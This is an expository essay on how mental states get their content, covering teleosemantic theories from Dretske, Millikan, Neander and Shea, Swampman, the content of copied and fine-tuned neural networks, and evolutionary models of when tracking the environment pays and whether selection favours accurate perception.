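In Fodor's test, we imagine changing one connection and consider what would happen to another. Experimenters can do something similar by changing the environment. Dretske observed that a thermometer in his room carries information about the temperature of his room and not of someone else's, even if both are at 72°F, because its reading would have been different only if the temperature in his own room had been different.

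Suppose one boiler heats two rooms, so they are always both hot or both cold, and the 90% detector is in the first room. Recordings of the temperatures and detector states will show 0.53 bits of mutual information between the detector and *each* room, because the boiler is a common cause of the second room's temperature and the detector's state. If an experimenter now heats or cools the second room separately, according to a coin toss, the detector carries no information about that room's temperature. It still carries 0.53 bits about the first room's temperature when the experimenter sets that the same way.

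Statisticians write $p(m\mid w)$ for the probability of an internal state $m$ when the environment is observed in condition $w$, and $p(m\mid do(w))$ for its probability when someone puts the environment in that condition. The two can differ because of a common cause, or because the internal state affects the environment. For example, a thermostat's "too cold" state turns on the heat, so in a record of its states and the room's temperature, that state is regularly followed by warming. The record alone isn't enough to tell how much of the dependence comes from sensing and how much from acting.

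A correlation that comes from a common cause can still be useful. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure leads to both, and turning the needle by hand does not bring rain. Dretske counted the barometer as carrying information about the coming weather because the connection is lawful and not a coincidence. It carries that information only while the same air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, so in a pressurised aircraft cabin its reading indicates little about the weather outside.

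Intervention can therefore show that the detector responds to the first room and not to the second, but it does not show that the brain state represents a dog rather than the dog's image on the retina. A photograph that puts the right image on the retina produces the brain state with no dog present, while a dog hidden behind a screen does not produce it. By this test, the state is tied more closely to the retinal image than to the dog.

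## How function sets the standard for accuracy

Covariation shows how strongly a state depends on each of its causes, but not which of them it is supposed to match. According to teleosemantics, the state's function determines this. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which is why its stopping counts as a failure. Similarly, a state can fail to match what it has the function of matching.

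Most defenders of teleosemantics explain function by history. The function of hearts is whatever earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to preserve hearts. A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. Very few sperm ever fertilise an egg, for example. A trait can also lose a function. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flying but no longer does, so a penguin's flippers are not malfunctioning when they fail to lift it. Saying that a trait is "supposed to" do something therefore states a fact about its past and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

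### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are often edible in its usual surroundings. Suppose someone flicks a black pellet past a frog, a signal in its visual system fires, and the frog snaps. The signal was wrong if it meant "food", but right if it meant "small, dark, moving thing", even though the frog got no food.

From 1986, Dretske developed the view that a state represents what it has the function of *indicating*. Nothing can indicate food when there is no food, but a state with the function of indicating food can fail to do so. Dretske saw that a state's function may be ambiguous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example, some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up to their deaths. The magnets then misrepresent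 if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field. The frog's signal is ambiguous in the same way.

Dretske's first solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, its state cannot have the function of indicating any fixed list of signs. But this requirement seems to rule out error in any perceptual system an animal is born with, such as the frog's. In 1988 he apparently narrowed the requirement to the kind of content that explains behaviour. For example, an animal may learn to reach right when a light comes on because the light indicates a peanut there.

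Ruth Millikan explained a signal's content by how the signal is used. In her theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer. The frog's visual system is the producer, and the mechanisms that launch the tongue are the consumer. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the normal way, which is how it succeeded on the past occasions that led selection to preserve it. Snapping helped ancestral frogs when it brought them food, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time, and it is false when the pellet triggers it. The theory also avoids the distance problem, because the food nourished those frogs and its image on the retina did not.

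Millikan also doesn't require the signal to be reliable. An alarm call can mean "eagle" even if there is only a 20% chance of an eagle when a monkey gives the call, provided that taking cover helped monkeys survive because there was sometimes an eagle.

However, besides food, ancestral frogs needed oxygen and flies that did not carry a fatal disease. A defender of Millikan can exclude oxygen from the signal's meaning because oxygen was present whether or not the signal fired. On disease, Millikan replied that the signal could mean "uninfected food" only if the visual system were sensitive to something that carried information about infection. But if most flies are healthy, a small, dark, moving thing is already some evidence of healthy food, so this reply may not rule out "uninfected food".

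Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with an example about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu an enjoyable brain state that is triggered by red things, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that no snorf are nearby, even if no living kimu has ever seen one. Yet a kimu would happily join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan nevertheless accepted that the state means no snorf are nearby.

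Karen Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wanted. It says that a sensory state represents what the system producing it has the function of *responding to*, and that a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. Ancestral frogs' eyes and brains responded to size, darkness and movement but never to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog had. The frog's signal therefore means "small, dark, moving thing", and the kimu's state means "red". Error is still possible, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

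Neander excluded the retinal image as what a visual state represents by distinguishing means from ends. Selection favoured responding to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. By similar reasoning, the state of the thermostat beside the lamp is about the temperature of the room, because its makers used a strip that responds to the air touching it as a means of responding to the room. The state is false because the lamp warms the air around the strip.

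| Theory | What fixes the content | What the frog's signal means | Is the pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the state has the function of indicating | Either food or a small, dark, moving thing | Unsettled |
| Millikan | What must hold for the response to succeed in the normal way | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | What the visual system has the function of responding to | A small, dark, moving thing | No |

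Everyone in this dispute agrees about how frogs work. Neander's answer fits research on vision, where researchers generally assume that an animal first represents the surface features of objects. Millikan's fits an explanation of why snapping keeps frogs alive. Some philosophers, including Dennett, accept that a frog's signal has no single exact content. That seems reasonable for frogs, but it means that function alone does not always determine whether a state is accurate.

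### Shea's task functions

Shea starts from the idea that representations are supposed to explain why a system succeeds or fails, so he has to say what counts as success. He defines it as a *task function*, an outcome that meets two conditions.

The outcome must be *robust*, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances. For example, people reaching for a target still touch it when experimenters secretly move the target during an eye movement. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes does. An ordinary thermostat may not meet it, because it responds only to the temperature of its strip.

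The outcome must also be *stabilised* or designed. It is stabilised if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now, through one of three processes:

- **Evolution.** The outcome contributed to the survival and reproduction of the system's ancestors.
- **Learning.** Feedback from the outcome made the system more disposed to produce it.
- **Persistence.** The outcome helped an individual organism stay alive. *E. coli* bacteria, for example, change direction when they detect a rising concentration of a harmful chemical.

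Shea limits persistence to organisms because otherwise too many things would have functions. A small rock on a river bed may stay where it is because it holds a larger rock in place above it, but staying there is not its task. He also counts deliberate design as a source of task functions, but design cannot explain where content originally comes from, because it depends on the designer's thoughts.

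Content then depends on how the system's internal states help it perform the task. One way they can help is through correlation. Like Scarantino, Shea holds that a state carries information about a condition if it makes that condition more or less probable. But he counts the information as *exploitable* only if the probability changes in the same direction throughout some region, for a single reason. The reason must be the same because a correlation may hold in two places by coincidence. Suppose a shade of green on meat comes from harmful bacteria, and the same shade on leaves comes from a plant toxin. Someone who falls ill after eating green meat and then avoids green leaves is right to avoid them only by luck.

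A state usually correlates with many things, and Shea takes its content to be the one whose correlation with the state most directly explains success. The frog's signal correlates with small black things, but this explains how frogs feed themselves only if we add that small black things are often food. The signal's correlation with flying food explains it without that addition, so the signal means something like "flying food". Shea's answer is close to Millikan's but does not require a separate consumer, which is hard to identify in a brain whose areas are densely interconnected.

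The other way is by *structural correspondence*, in which relations between internal states match relations between things in the world. Cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat can use these links to work out a short route to food. Such correspondences are easy to find. Even the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the towns and rivers of India under some mapping. Shea counts a correspondence only if the system's processing is sensitive to the internal relation, the external relation matters to the system's task, and the match between them helps explain how the system performs that task. The rat's cells meet these conditions, which rule out the pebbles and most of the arbitrary relations behind Newman's objection.

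The honeybee dance shows how strict the conditions are. A returning bee dances to show others where nectar is, and different dances correspond systematically to different directions. But a bee that follows one dance does not compare it with others, so in Shea's view the dance represents the nectar's location by correlation alone.

### A robot and its charger

Shea illustrates the account with a simple device that moves along a line. Suppose the line is ten metres long and the charger is at the eight-metre mark. The robot has an internal register $r$ that varies with its position and another, $t$, that sets where it will stop. It subtracts one from the other,

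$$\delta=t-r,$$

and a fourth component, $a$, turns the result into a speed for the wheels. At first $t$ changes at random, and the robot stops in all sorts of places. When it happens to stop at the charger, the recharge fixes $t$ at 8, and from then on it returns there from any starting point. Reaching the charger is now a task function because feedback has stabilised it. Keeping the battery full would not be enough by itself, since the robot is not an organism.

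Now suppose that electrical noise adds 2 to $r$ when the robot is at six metres.

| Vehicle | Content | Normal run, robot at 3 m | Noisy run, robot at 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | The robot's position | 3, correct | 8, wrong |
| $t$ | The charger's position | 8, correct | 8, correct |
| $\delta$ | The distance to the charger | 5, correct | 0, wrong |
| $a$ | The speed of the wheels | Forward, correct | Stopped, correct |

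The robot stops two metres short because $r$ misrepresents its position. If a lamp at one end of the bench makes the light gradually dimmer towards the other, $r$ also correlates with brightness. But brightness helps explain how the robot reaches the charger only because it varies with position. For such cases, Shea suggests finding the correlation whose strengthening would most increase the rate of success, which here is the correlation with position.

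The test does not remove every ambiguity. In this robot's life the charger is the only place worth reaching, so $t$ could mean "the charger is at 8" or "somewhere worth reaching is at 8". Shea accepts that nothing decides between them. Other critics think his conditions are too easy to meet, because they seem to imply that many plants and bacteria have representations. Frances Egan argued that the account tacitly depends on the theorist's purposes, and Shea answered her in a reply to his reviewers. In the book he maintains that facts about what causally explains what are objective. His defence then depends largely on whether it is also an objective fact which explanation is the most direct.

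### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined random events in a swamp producing an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman would talk like Davidson and fool his friends, but no process of selection or learning would have shaped him. According to standard teleosemantics, none of Swampman's states is about anything, so none of them is true or false.

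Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman has no beliefs. Millikan and Neander compared content to water. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, but no such water was possible. Similarly, a Swampman with beliefs may be imaginable but impossible. David Papineau replied that teleosemantics is a theory about what beliefs are in the actual world, which contains no Swampman. Others define function without appealing to history, for example by what would contribute to an organism's fitness. Shea objects that almost anything would contribute to fitness in some circumstances, and that future benefits cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now.

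His own reply is that Swampman's internal states have no contents at first but soon acquire them. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has created in a swamp. One reaches for the grapes it sees and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At the moment of creation, he argues, there is no real sense in which one is succeeding and the other failing. After a while, reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and feedback has reinforced the habit, while reaching to the right has not benefited the second. The first monkey's reaching now has a function, and the states that guide it have contents.

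This is much easier to accept than the view that Swampman would have no beliefs even after a long life, but it is still odd. The first monkey's first and hundredth reaches for a grape involve the same brain activity and movement, and an observer who said that it reached because it saw the grape would predict both equally well. Shea has a good reason to deny that the first reach can yet count as a success by the monkey's own standards, but it is less clear that the monkey's state was not about the grape.

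### Copies and retrained networks

Neural networks make some of these questions practical. Landau and Keren point out that a theory based only on biological evolution would struggle to explain how language models could represent anything, but they think Shea's emphasis on learning allows for that possibility. Training is a feedback process that preserves whatever helps a network succeed. Shea also mentions that a network's correlations with the world can develop during the same training that gives them a use.

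A copied network differs from Swampman because its resemblance to the original is not a coincidence. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes inputs, have their values because those values worked in the original. Shea's definitions allow a "system" to be a lineage as well as an individual, so a copy could plausibly share the original's functions from the start. A file of random numbers that happened to match those weights exactly would have no such history. Unlike the copy, a network using that file would have no states with content when it first ran, even though an engineer could find no difference between the two files.

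Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can change what a state means. Suppose engineers train a network to find photographs of dogs, and one of its units comes to respond to dogs. They then fine-tune the network to find photographs taken outdoors, and it continues to rely on that unit because most of the dogs in the new examples are outdoors. Before fine-tuning, the unit's response to a photograph of a dog on a sofa was accurate. Afterwards, on Shea's account, the same response is probably an error, because the unit's correlation with outdoor scenes now explains the network's success. On an account like Neander's, the unit may still mean "dog", because it responds to dogs. Partway through fine-tuning, there may be no definite answer about what the unit means, because stabilisation comes in degrees.

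If the engineers give the network a new job without training it further, its learned functions stay the same, but their intentions may also give it a designed function, which can conflict with the learned ones. In Shea's example, someone uses a glow worm as a switch to turn on the heating after dark, which is not what the glow worm evolved to do. Landau and Keren therefore question whether it makes sense to ask what a network's states represent without specifying a task.

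### Optimisation without biology

A more general version of teleosemantics, not limited to biology, holds that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The process might be evolution, the training of a network, or a person's choice of words. On this view, a thermometer is about the room and not the reverse because manufacturers adjust thermometers to fit rooms, even though each carries the same amount of information about the other. The view also allows for beliefs that are almost entirely wrong. A blindfolded person in Paris who thinks they are in London may have a detailed picture of the nearby streets that fits nothing around them, but the picture is still an attempt to match their surroundings.

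One objection is that this leads to a regress. If a word's meaning depends on what the speaker was trying to match, it depends on what the speaker's thoughts mean, and we then have to explain what gave those thoughts their meaning. Natural selection can end the regress because it optimises without having thoughts. But the frog example shows that selection may not determine a single thing that a signal should match.

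Lies are another difficulty, because a liar chooses words for their effect on the listener and not for their accuracy. It therefore seems that the words in a lie would not have their usual meaning. The best answer is that a word's public meaning comes from the whole community of speakers, who correct one another's misuse, and can differ from what a particular speaker is trying to achieve. A similar worry arises about any agent that chooses its words purely for their results. Such an agent may still aim at accuracy, but only while accuracy serves its purposes.

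The definition also needs an addition to cover commands and desires, which succeed when the world changes to fit them. A thermostat's dial works this way, since the device heats the room to match the setting. The phrase "reflect accurately" also assumes there is already a correct way to read the symbol. A detector with its labels reversed carries as much information as one with the right labels, so the optimisation has to favour a particular reading as well as high information content.

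### Where organised use comes from

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that teleosemantics cannot explain how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu accepts that natural selection does not itself involve meaning, but argues that selection can give a state content only if the system already uses that state to guide what it does. In Wu's view, such a system already has representations, so the theory assumes that the change it needs to explain has already happened.

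This hardly weakens teleosemantics as an account of accuracy. Wu says that the theory was built to explain which content a state has, and does not claim that it fails at this. Teleosemantics can also be defended as an account of origins. Early in the frog's ancestry, a cell that reacted to movement might by chance have connected to a muscle. We can describe that connection in purely causal terms, without assuming that the cell represented anything. Selection could then have preserved the connection because it brought in food. Likewise, the robot was already subtracting $r$ from $t$ before its first recharge, when $t$ was still random, and $t$ came to represent the charger's position only later.

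The reply works only if this sort of use is enough for representation, but Wu requires more. The system's operations must be sensitive to what the state is about, and its own organisation must register a mismatch as a failure, so that the error is not just an outside observer's judgement. The robot does not meet that standard, because when it stops two metres short, $\delta$ is zero and everything inside it is the same as when it arrives.

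## When tracking the environment pays, and whether it favours accuracy

The robot on the line needed a record of its position only because it started from different places. If it had always started at three metres, it could have rolled forward five metres and stopped without sensing anything. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made a general claim of this sort, which he called the *environmental complexity thesis*. He wrote in *Naturalism and teleology* (1996) that the function of cognition is "to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". By complexity he meant variety in an environment's conditions, over time or from place to place. "Function" has the same historical sense as in teleosemantics, so the claim is that cognition exists because it enabled agents to deal with variety.

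Godfrey-Smith added two conditions, which Seth discusses in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* (2002). The environment must vary in ways that affect the organism's well-being, and whatever matters must have a stable relation to something the organism can observe. Tracking the phase of the moon is of little use to most office workers because it makes little difference to them, even though it varies and is easy to see. A lottery player would benefit greatly from knowing next week's numbers, but trying to track them is useless because nothing the player can observe indicates them.

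Godfrey-Smith claimed only that variety in the environment is necessary for cognition, so cognition may not evolve even where both conditions hold. *The animal sensorimotor organization* argues that environmental variety is not enough to explain how animal cognition began, and gives more weight to how animals' bodies are organised.

### A cue that is right three times in four

In *Adaptive plasticity*, a later chapter of the same book (1996), Godfrey-Smith considered when an organism should respond to an imperfect cue and when it should do the same thing regardless. Suppose a vole comes out of its burrow every evening and can either feed or hide. An owl is nearby on 20% of evenings. The vole's only cue is a rustling sound, which is 75% reliable because it occurs on three-quarters of the evenings with an owl and one-quarter of those without.

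If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the vole should ignore the cue and feed every evening. That is wrong 20% of the time, while following the cue is wrong 25% of the time. Even after a rustle, the probability of an owl is only 43% (15/35), because rustling occurs with an owl on 15% of all evenings and without one on 20%.

But feeding near an owl is usually a much worse mistake than missing a meal. The table shows the average harm per evening if hiding for no reason counts as 1 unit of harm and feeding near an owl counts as 1, 4 or 20.

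| Cost of feeding near an owl | Always feed | Always hide | Follow the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Following the rustle is best when the vole loses between 1⅓ and 12 by feeding near an owl. If the loss is smaller, the vole should always feed, and if it is larger, the vole should always hide, because a cue that misses a quarter of the owls is too dangerous to trust. The rustle carries 0.12 bits of mutual information about owls in all three rows, so the amount of information does not determine whether the cue is worth using.

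In the middle row, following the cue halves the vole's losses, even though 57% of its alarms are false. Millikan's eagle alarm can be useful for the same reason.

### Sensors that evolve along with their use

The vole's cue has a fixed reliability, but natural selection can change an animal's sensors as well as how it responds to them. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modelled both changes together. Their example is a jellyfish that swims away when it feels a predator's touch. In the model, a prey animal receives a signal whose strength varies randomly around 0 when there is no predator and around $y$ when there is one. The animal flees if the signal exceeds a threshold. A larger $y$ makes predators easier to detect but uses more energy. An unbiased animal has a threshold halfway between 0 and $y$, while one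 with a lower threshold flees on weaker evidence.

The animal competes with a rival that has no sensor and always flees. Turner and colleagues define the complexity of the environment as the ratio between the two costs that errors can bring:

$$\gamma=\frac{\text{cost of fleeing for nothing}\times P(\text{no predator})}{\text{cost of missing a predator}\times P(\text{predator})}$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, both errors matter equally. When it is close to 0, avoiding predators matters far more than saving energy, and they call the environment *regular*. An animal with a sensor does better than its rival if

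$$\gamma\,P(\text{stay}\mid\text{no predator})-P(\text{stay}\mid\text{predator})>\kappa y$$

where $\kappa$ is the energy cost of the sensor, scaled in the same way. The vole fits this formula if its cue costs nothing. The condition becomes $0.75\gamma>0.25$, so $\gamma$ must be more than a third, which corresponds to a cost of less than 12 for feeding near an owl.

As Godfrey-Smith's thesis suggests, greater complexity allowed a wider range of sensors and thresholds to succeed. But sensing still evolved under moderate regularity. An animal with a poor sensor could beat its rival if it was biased towards fleeing, because few of its many mistakes were deadly. This matters because the first sensors to arise by mutation are probably poor.

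The model also helps explain why animals with sharp senses often act as if they did not trust them. The best investment in a sensor depends on the sum of the losses from the two errors (strictly, of their logarithms), and the best bias depends on the difference between them. A deadlier predator increases both the sum and the difference, so selection favours a better sensor and a greater readiness to flee whatever it detects. African grazing animals, for example, have keen senses, but the more vulnerable species flee more readily.

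In one simulation, predators became deadlier and $\gamma$ fell from 0.86 to 0.43. Populations that already had good sensors evolved better ones, while those with poorer sensors were outcompeted by animals that always fled. The same change therefore led to more cognition in some lineages and none in others. The model has only one kind of decision and no learning, and Turner and colleagues did not test its results on real animals. The results do show that selection can favour an animal that is wrong more often than it needs to be.

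Seth's own models varied the reliability of information more directly. In one, an evolutionary algorithm shaped the control mechanisms of simulated robots that had to find their way home. Robots with reliable sensors evolved to use only one sense, while robots with noisy sensors combined several. In another, strategies played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Seth added noise at different points in the game and observed whether the strategies evolved longer memories. He could predict which kinds of noise would favour memory using the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's principle that an agent facing varied disturbances can keep its situation steady only by varying its responses.

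Seth also describes a model by Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau in which agents lived on a grid with resources spread evenly, at random or in waves. In well-adapted populations, the variety of the agents' responses came close to the variety of what they could perceive. The differences between the agents' rules disappeared, which suggests that the agents had adapted to the environment and were not just behaving randomly.

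Experiments with robots complicate Godfrey-Smith's second condition. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had robots tell triangles from squares, and let the placement of the robots' sensors evolve. The problem looked difficult but became trivial once the sensors were in suitable positions. Whether an environment offers a reliable cue therefore depends partly on the agent's body.

### What a bit is worth to a lineage

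Bergstrom and Lachmann (2005), in *The fitness value of information*, worked out how much a cue is worth when a whole population shares the same risk. A drought, for example, affects every plant in a valley at once, whereas an owl that catches one vole leaves the others unharmed.

Suppose an annual plant can grow in a form suited to wet years or in a form suited to dry years, and a plant in the wrong form leaves no offspring. A lineage that always took the wet form would do well in most years and die out in the first dry one. Over many years, selection favours lineages that produce some plants of each form, a strategy called *bet-hedging*. Because each year's growth multiplies the last, these lineages maximise the average logarithm of yearly growth. Let wet and dry years have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, let a plant in the right form leave $f_1$ offspring in a wet year or $f_2$ in a dry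 one, and let a fraction $x$ of the plants take the wet form. The long-run growth rate is

$$R(x)=p_1\log_2(f_1x)+p_2\log_2\bigl(f_2(1-x)\bigr)$$

It is highest when $p_1/x=p_2/(1-x)$, which gives $x=p_1$. If 80% of years are wet, 80% of the plants should take the wet form, however many offspring they would have.

Now suppose the seeds can detect a cue $c$. By the same reasoning, the fraction of plants in each form should equal the probability of that kind of year given the cue. Writing $w$ for the kind of year, the increase in growth is

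$$R_{\text{cue}}-R_{\text{no cue}}=\sum_{w,c}p(w,c)\log_2\frac{f_w\,p(w\mid c)}{f_w\,p(w)}=I(W;C)$$

The numbers of offspring cancel, leaving the same mutual information that measured how well a detector tracked heat and cold. Each bit adds one doubling of the population per generation.

If the cue is 75% reliable and 80% of years are wet, the cue is worth 0.12 bits. A lineage that uses it grows about 9% more each year than one that does not, and is twice as large after about eight years. The vole's cue was equally reliable but useless when both mistakes were equally harmful. The plants benefit from theirs because even a small shift towards the dry form before a dry year saves part of the lineage. After a cue for a dry year, 43% of them should take the dry form. *When unreliable cues are good enough* (2013) describes such strategies as a balance between responding to a cue and hedging against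 its errors.

The exact result holds only if plants in the wrong form leave no offspring. If they instead leave half as many as plants in the right form, a dry year is no longer fatal, and without the cue the lineage does best when every plant takes the wet form. The same cue then adds only 0.01 bits to the growth rate. In general, mutual information sets an upper bound on what a cue can add. Bergstrom and Lachmann found that as one environment becomes more common, the value of a cue that is always right changes smoothly from a measure based on information to the ordinary measure based on payoffs.

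Bacteria are a possible test case, since a few cells in some populations stop dividing as a hedge against antibiotics. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) noted that no experiment had yet shown whether bacteria reach the maximum growth advantage that information theory allows.

Organisms also take time to respond. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, modelled populations whose members switch between two forms while the environment switches between two conditions. They measured growth on a scale from 0, where form and environment are independent, to 1, where every individual always has the right form. In the symmetric version of the model, a population whose members match the environment 75% of the time shares 0.19 bits of information with it and gets half of the possible benefit. At 90%, it shares 0.53 bits and gets 80% of the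 benefit, so the benefit per bit falls as information increases. More information always meant more growth if the overall frequencies of the forms and conditions stayed the same. When the environment changed too quickly for the population to adjust, both information and growth were low.

### Seeds whose age is a clue

In the examples so far, the organism senses something outside itself. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, showed that an organism can also benefit from an internal state that involves no sensing, such as the age of a seed.

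In their model, a seed that germinates produces four new seeds in a good year and none in a bad year. A dormant seed has a 90% chance of surviving until the next year. Runs of good years last five years on average but can end at any time. Runs of bad years also last about five years, give or take two. If the seeds have no information, the best strategy is for a constant fraction to germinate each year, about 35% with these numbers.

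A seed's age, however, is evidence about the weather. A new seed exists only if its parent germinated in a good year, so last year was good, and there is an 80% chance that this year will be too. A seed that has been dormant for some time is more likely to be in a run of bad years, and can do better by waiting for the run to end.

Law and Xue simulated a long sequence of years and found that the probability of a good year depended on the age of the seeds. When the fraction that germinated could vary with age, the population grew faster than with the best constant fraction. Growth increased with each additional age the seeds could respond to, then levelled off once the number of ages exceeded the usual length of a run of bad years. When each year's weather was independent of the previous year's, age carried no useful information and a constant fraction was best.

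This is an unusual way for an internal state to carry information, because a dormant seed gets a year older every year whatever the weather. The correlation arises because good years add new seeds and bad years destroy the ones that germinate. Law and Xue describe age as a memory of the lineage's past, and it saves the plant the resources it would need to grow a sensor.

### Fitness against truth

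The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection does not favour more and more accurate perception, even if information about the environment can increase growth. According to their *interface theory of perception*, what people perceive is like the icons on a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon helps someone to open a file, but the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular. *Objects of consciousness* likewise argues that something in the world causes people to see a lion, and that they should run from it, but that it almost certainly does not resemble a lion.

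The argument often begins with a resource that is best in moderation, such as salt. Suppose places contain between one and six units of salt, each amount equally common, and an animal sees every place as either pale or dark. It chooses between two places at a time. The table compares an animal whose colours separate low amounts from high ones with an animal whose colours separate good places from bad ones.

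| Units of salt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Colours that follow the amount | Pale | Pale | Pale | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| Colours that follow the payoff | Pale | Pale | Dark | Dark | Pale | Pale |

For the animal whose colours follow the amount, pale and dark places are equally good on average, so it can do no better than choose at random and averages 3. The other animal chooses a dark place whenever it can and averages 4. Dividing the amounts at a different point raises the first animal's average, but no two-colour scheme that keeps the amounts in order averages more than 3.5. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, found similar advantages in evolutionary games, under particular assumptions about payoffs and costs.

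The winning animal has slightly less information about salt (0.92 bits compared with 1 bit), but that is not why it wins. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) examines every way of sorting four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, into categories. If the task is to name the first digit, two categories are enough for a perfect score if they separate 00 and 01 from 10 and 11. A three-category scheme that groups 00 with 10 carries more information, 1.5 bits instead of 1, but can be right only 75% of the time. Splitting a scheme's categories further raised its best possible score in 90 of 135 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other 45. A coarser scheme can win only if it preserves a distinction that its rival loses, or if finer perception takes more resources.

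*The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) models fitness as depending on both the errors an organism makes and the resources it uses to process information. Organisms that evolve more efficient processing can make finer distinctions. But if their environment becomes more complex faster than their processing improves, their perception stays at the boundary between coarse and fine.

Describing the winning animal's perceptions as false is also misleading. The dark state occurs when there are three or four units of salt, and on most of the theories of function discussed earlier, something close to that would be its accuracy condition, which the animal always meets. The animal's colours do not preserve the order of the amounts, but a state can be accurate without resembling what it represents, just as the word "salt" refers to salt without resembling it.

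*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general argument for Hoffman's position. It compares two strategies for choosing between territories. Both strategies receive the same signals. The way the world produces those signals and the payoff from each state of the world are fixed. The "truth" strategy uses Bayes' rule to find each territory's most probable state, then chooses the territory whose most probable state has the highest payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy calculates each territory's expected payoff given its signal, then chooses the territory with the highest expected payoff.

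For example, an animal might receive these signals about two territories, with the same payoffs for salt as before:

| Territory | What the signal makes probable | Payoff of the most probable amount | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 units (40%), 1 unit (30%) or 6 units (30%) | 6 | 2.4 |
| Right | 2 units (60%) or 3 units (40%) | 3 | 4.2 |

The truth strategy goes left and the fitness-only strategy goes right, where it does better on average. Across all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the theorem states that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates the truth strategy with a probability of at least

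$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of different perceptual states. With four states the bound is one-third, with 11 it is 80%, and with 101 it is 98%. A dominated strategy eventually dies out in the evolutionary game.

The mathematics is sound, but the truth strategy has an unnecessary handicap. It uses only the most probable amount, even when the others are collectively more probable. An animal that remembered every probability in the table could work out the average payoffs and would go right. It would do as well as the fitness-only strategy while representing the salt as accurately as the signals allowed. The theorem therefore shows that acting on a single best guess is a disadvantage, which is a much weaker result than showing that representing the world is a disadvantage.

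### Many goals and combined signals

The theorem also assumes a single payoff function. Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) instead ran evolutionary simulations with multiple goals. They pointed out that perception changes little when a person's goals change. For example, a stick looks the same to someone who wants firewood as it does to someone who wants a weapon. A perceptual system that cannot readjust to each goal has to serve them all. In the simulations, the difference between an "interface" and a veridical perceptual system disappeared as the number of independent goals increased, and the fittest systems could be those that represented the world as it is.

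The salt example shows why. Suppose the animal sometimes wants to eat salt and sometimes wants to store as much as it can. Colours that follow the eating payoff make one unit look like six, so they are a poor guide for storing, which requires telling all six amounts apart. With enough colours, perceptions that separate the six amounts serve both goals perfectly, whereas the three classes that are enough for eating do not. *Between Interface and Truth* develops the idea mathematically and concludes that selection favours exactly the distinctions an organism's tasks require. This partly supports both sides, because many tasks require many distinctions, but a difference that affects none of them can remain invisible. The discussion of control covers a related theorem about the internal models of agents with many goals.

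Goals can also change over evolutionary time. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues modelled organisms that detect information with no apparent use. They concluded that an organism with at least partly accurate visual representations would generally be more successful than its competitor, even if it used no more bits. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) argues that shortcuts are not good enough for seeing where things are, so animals need accurate models of space.

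An earlier argument by Hoffman's colleagues bears on these replies. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) showed that almost no possible payoff functions preserve structures in the world, such as the order of a set of amounts. If six amounts of salt have six different payoffs, for instance, the payoffs can occur in 720 orders, and they rise steadily with the amount in only one. So even if several goals force an animal to distinguish six amounts, it might perceive them as six unrelated colours, with nothing to indicate that five units lie between four and six.

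That is a fair reply to anyone who infers resemblance from the number of distinctions, but it is a weaker argument about real animals because it counts every possible payoff function equally. Similar amounts of water usually have similar value, and a predator generally becomes more dangerous as it gets closer. Order is also useful to an animal that acquires new goals. If its perceptions preserved the order, it could learn a few values and estimate the rest, whereas with six unrelated colours it would have to learn each value separately for every goal.

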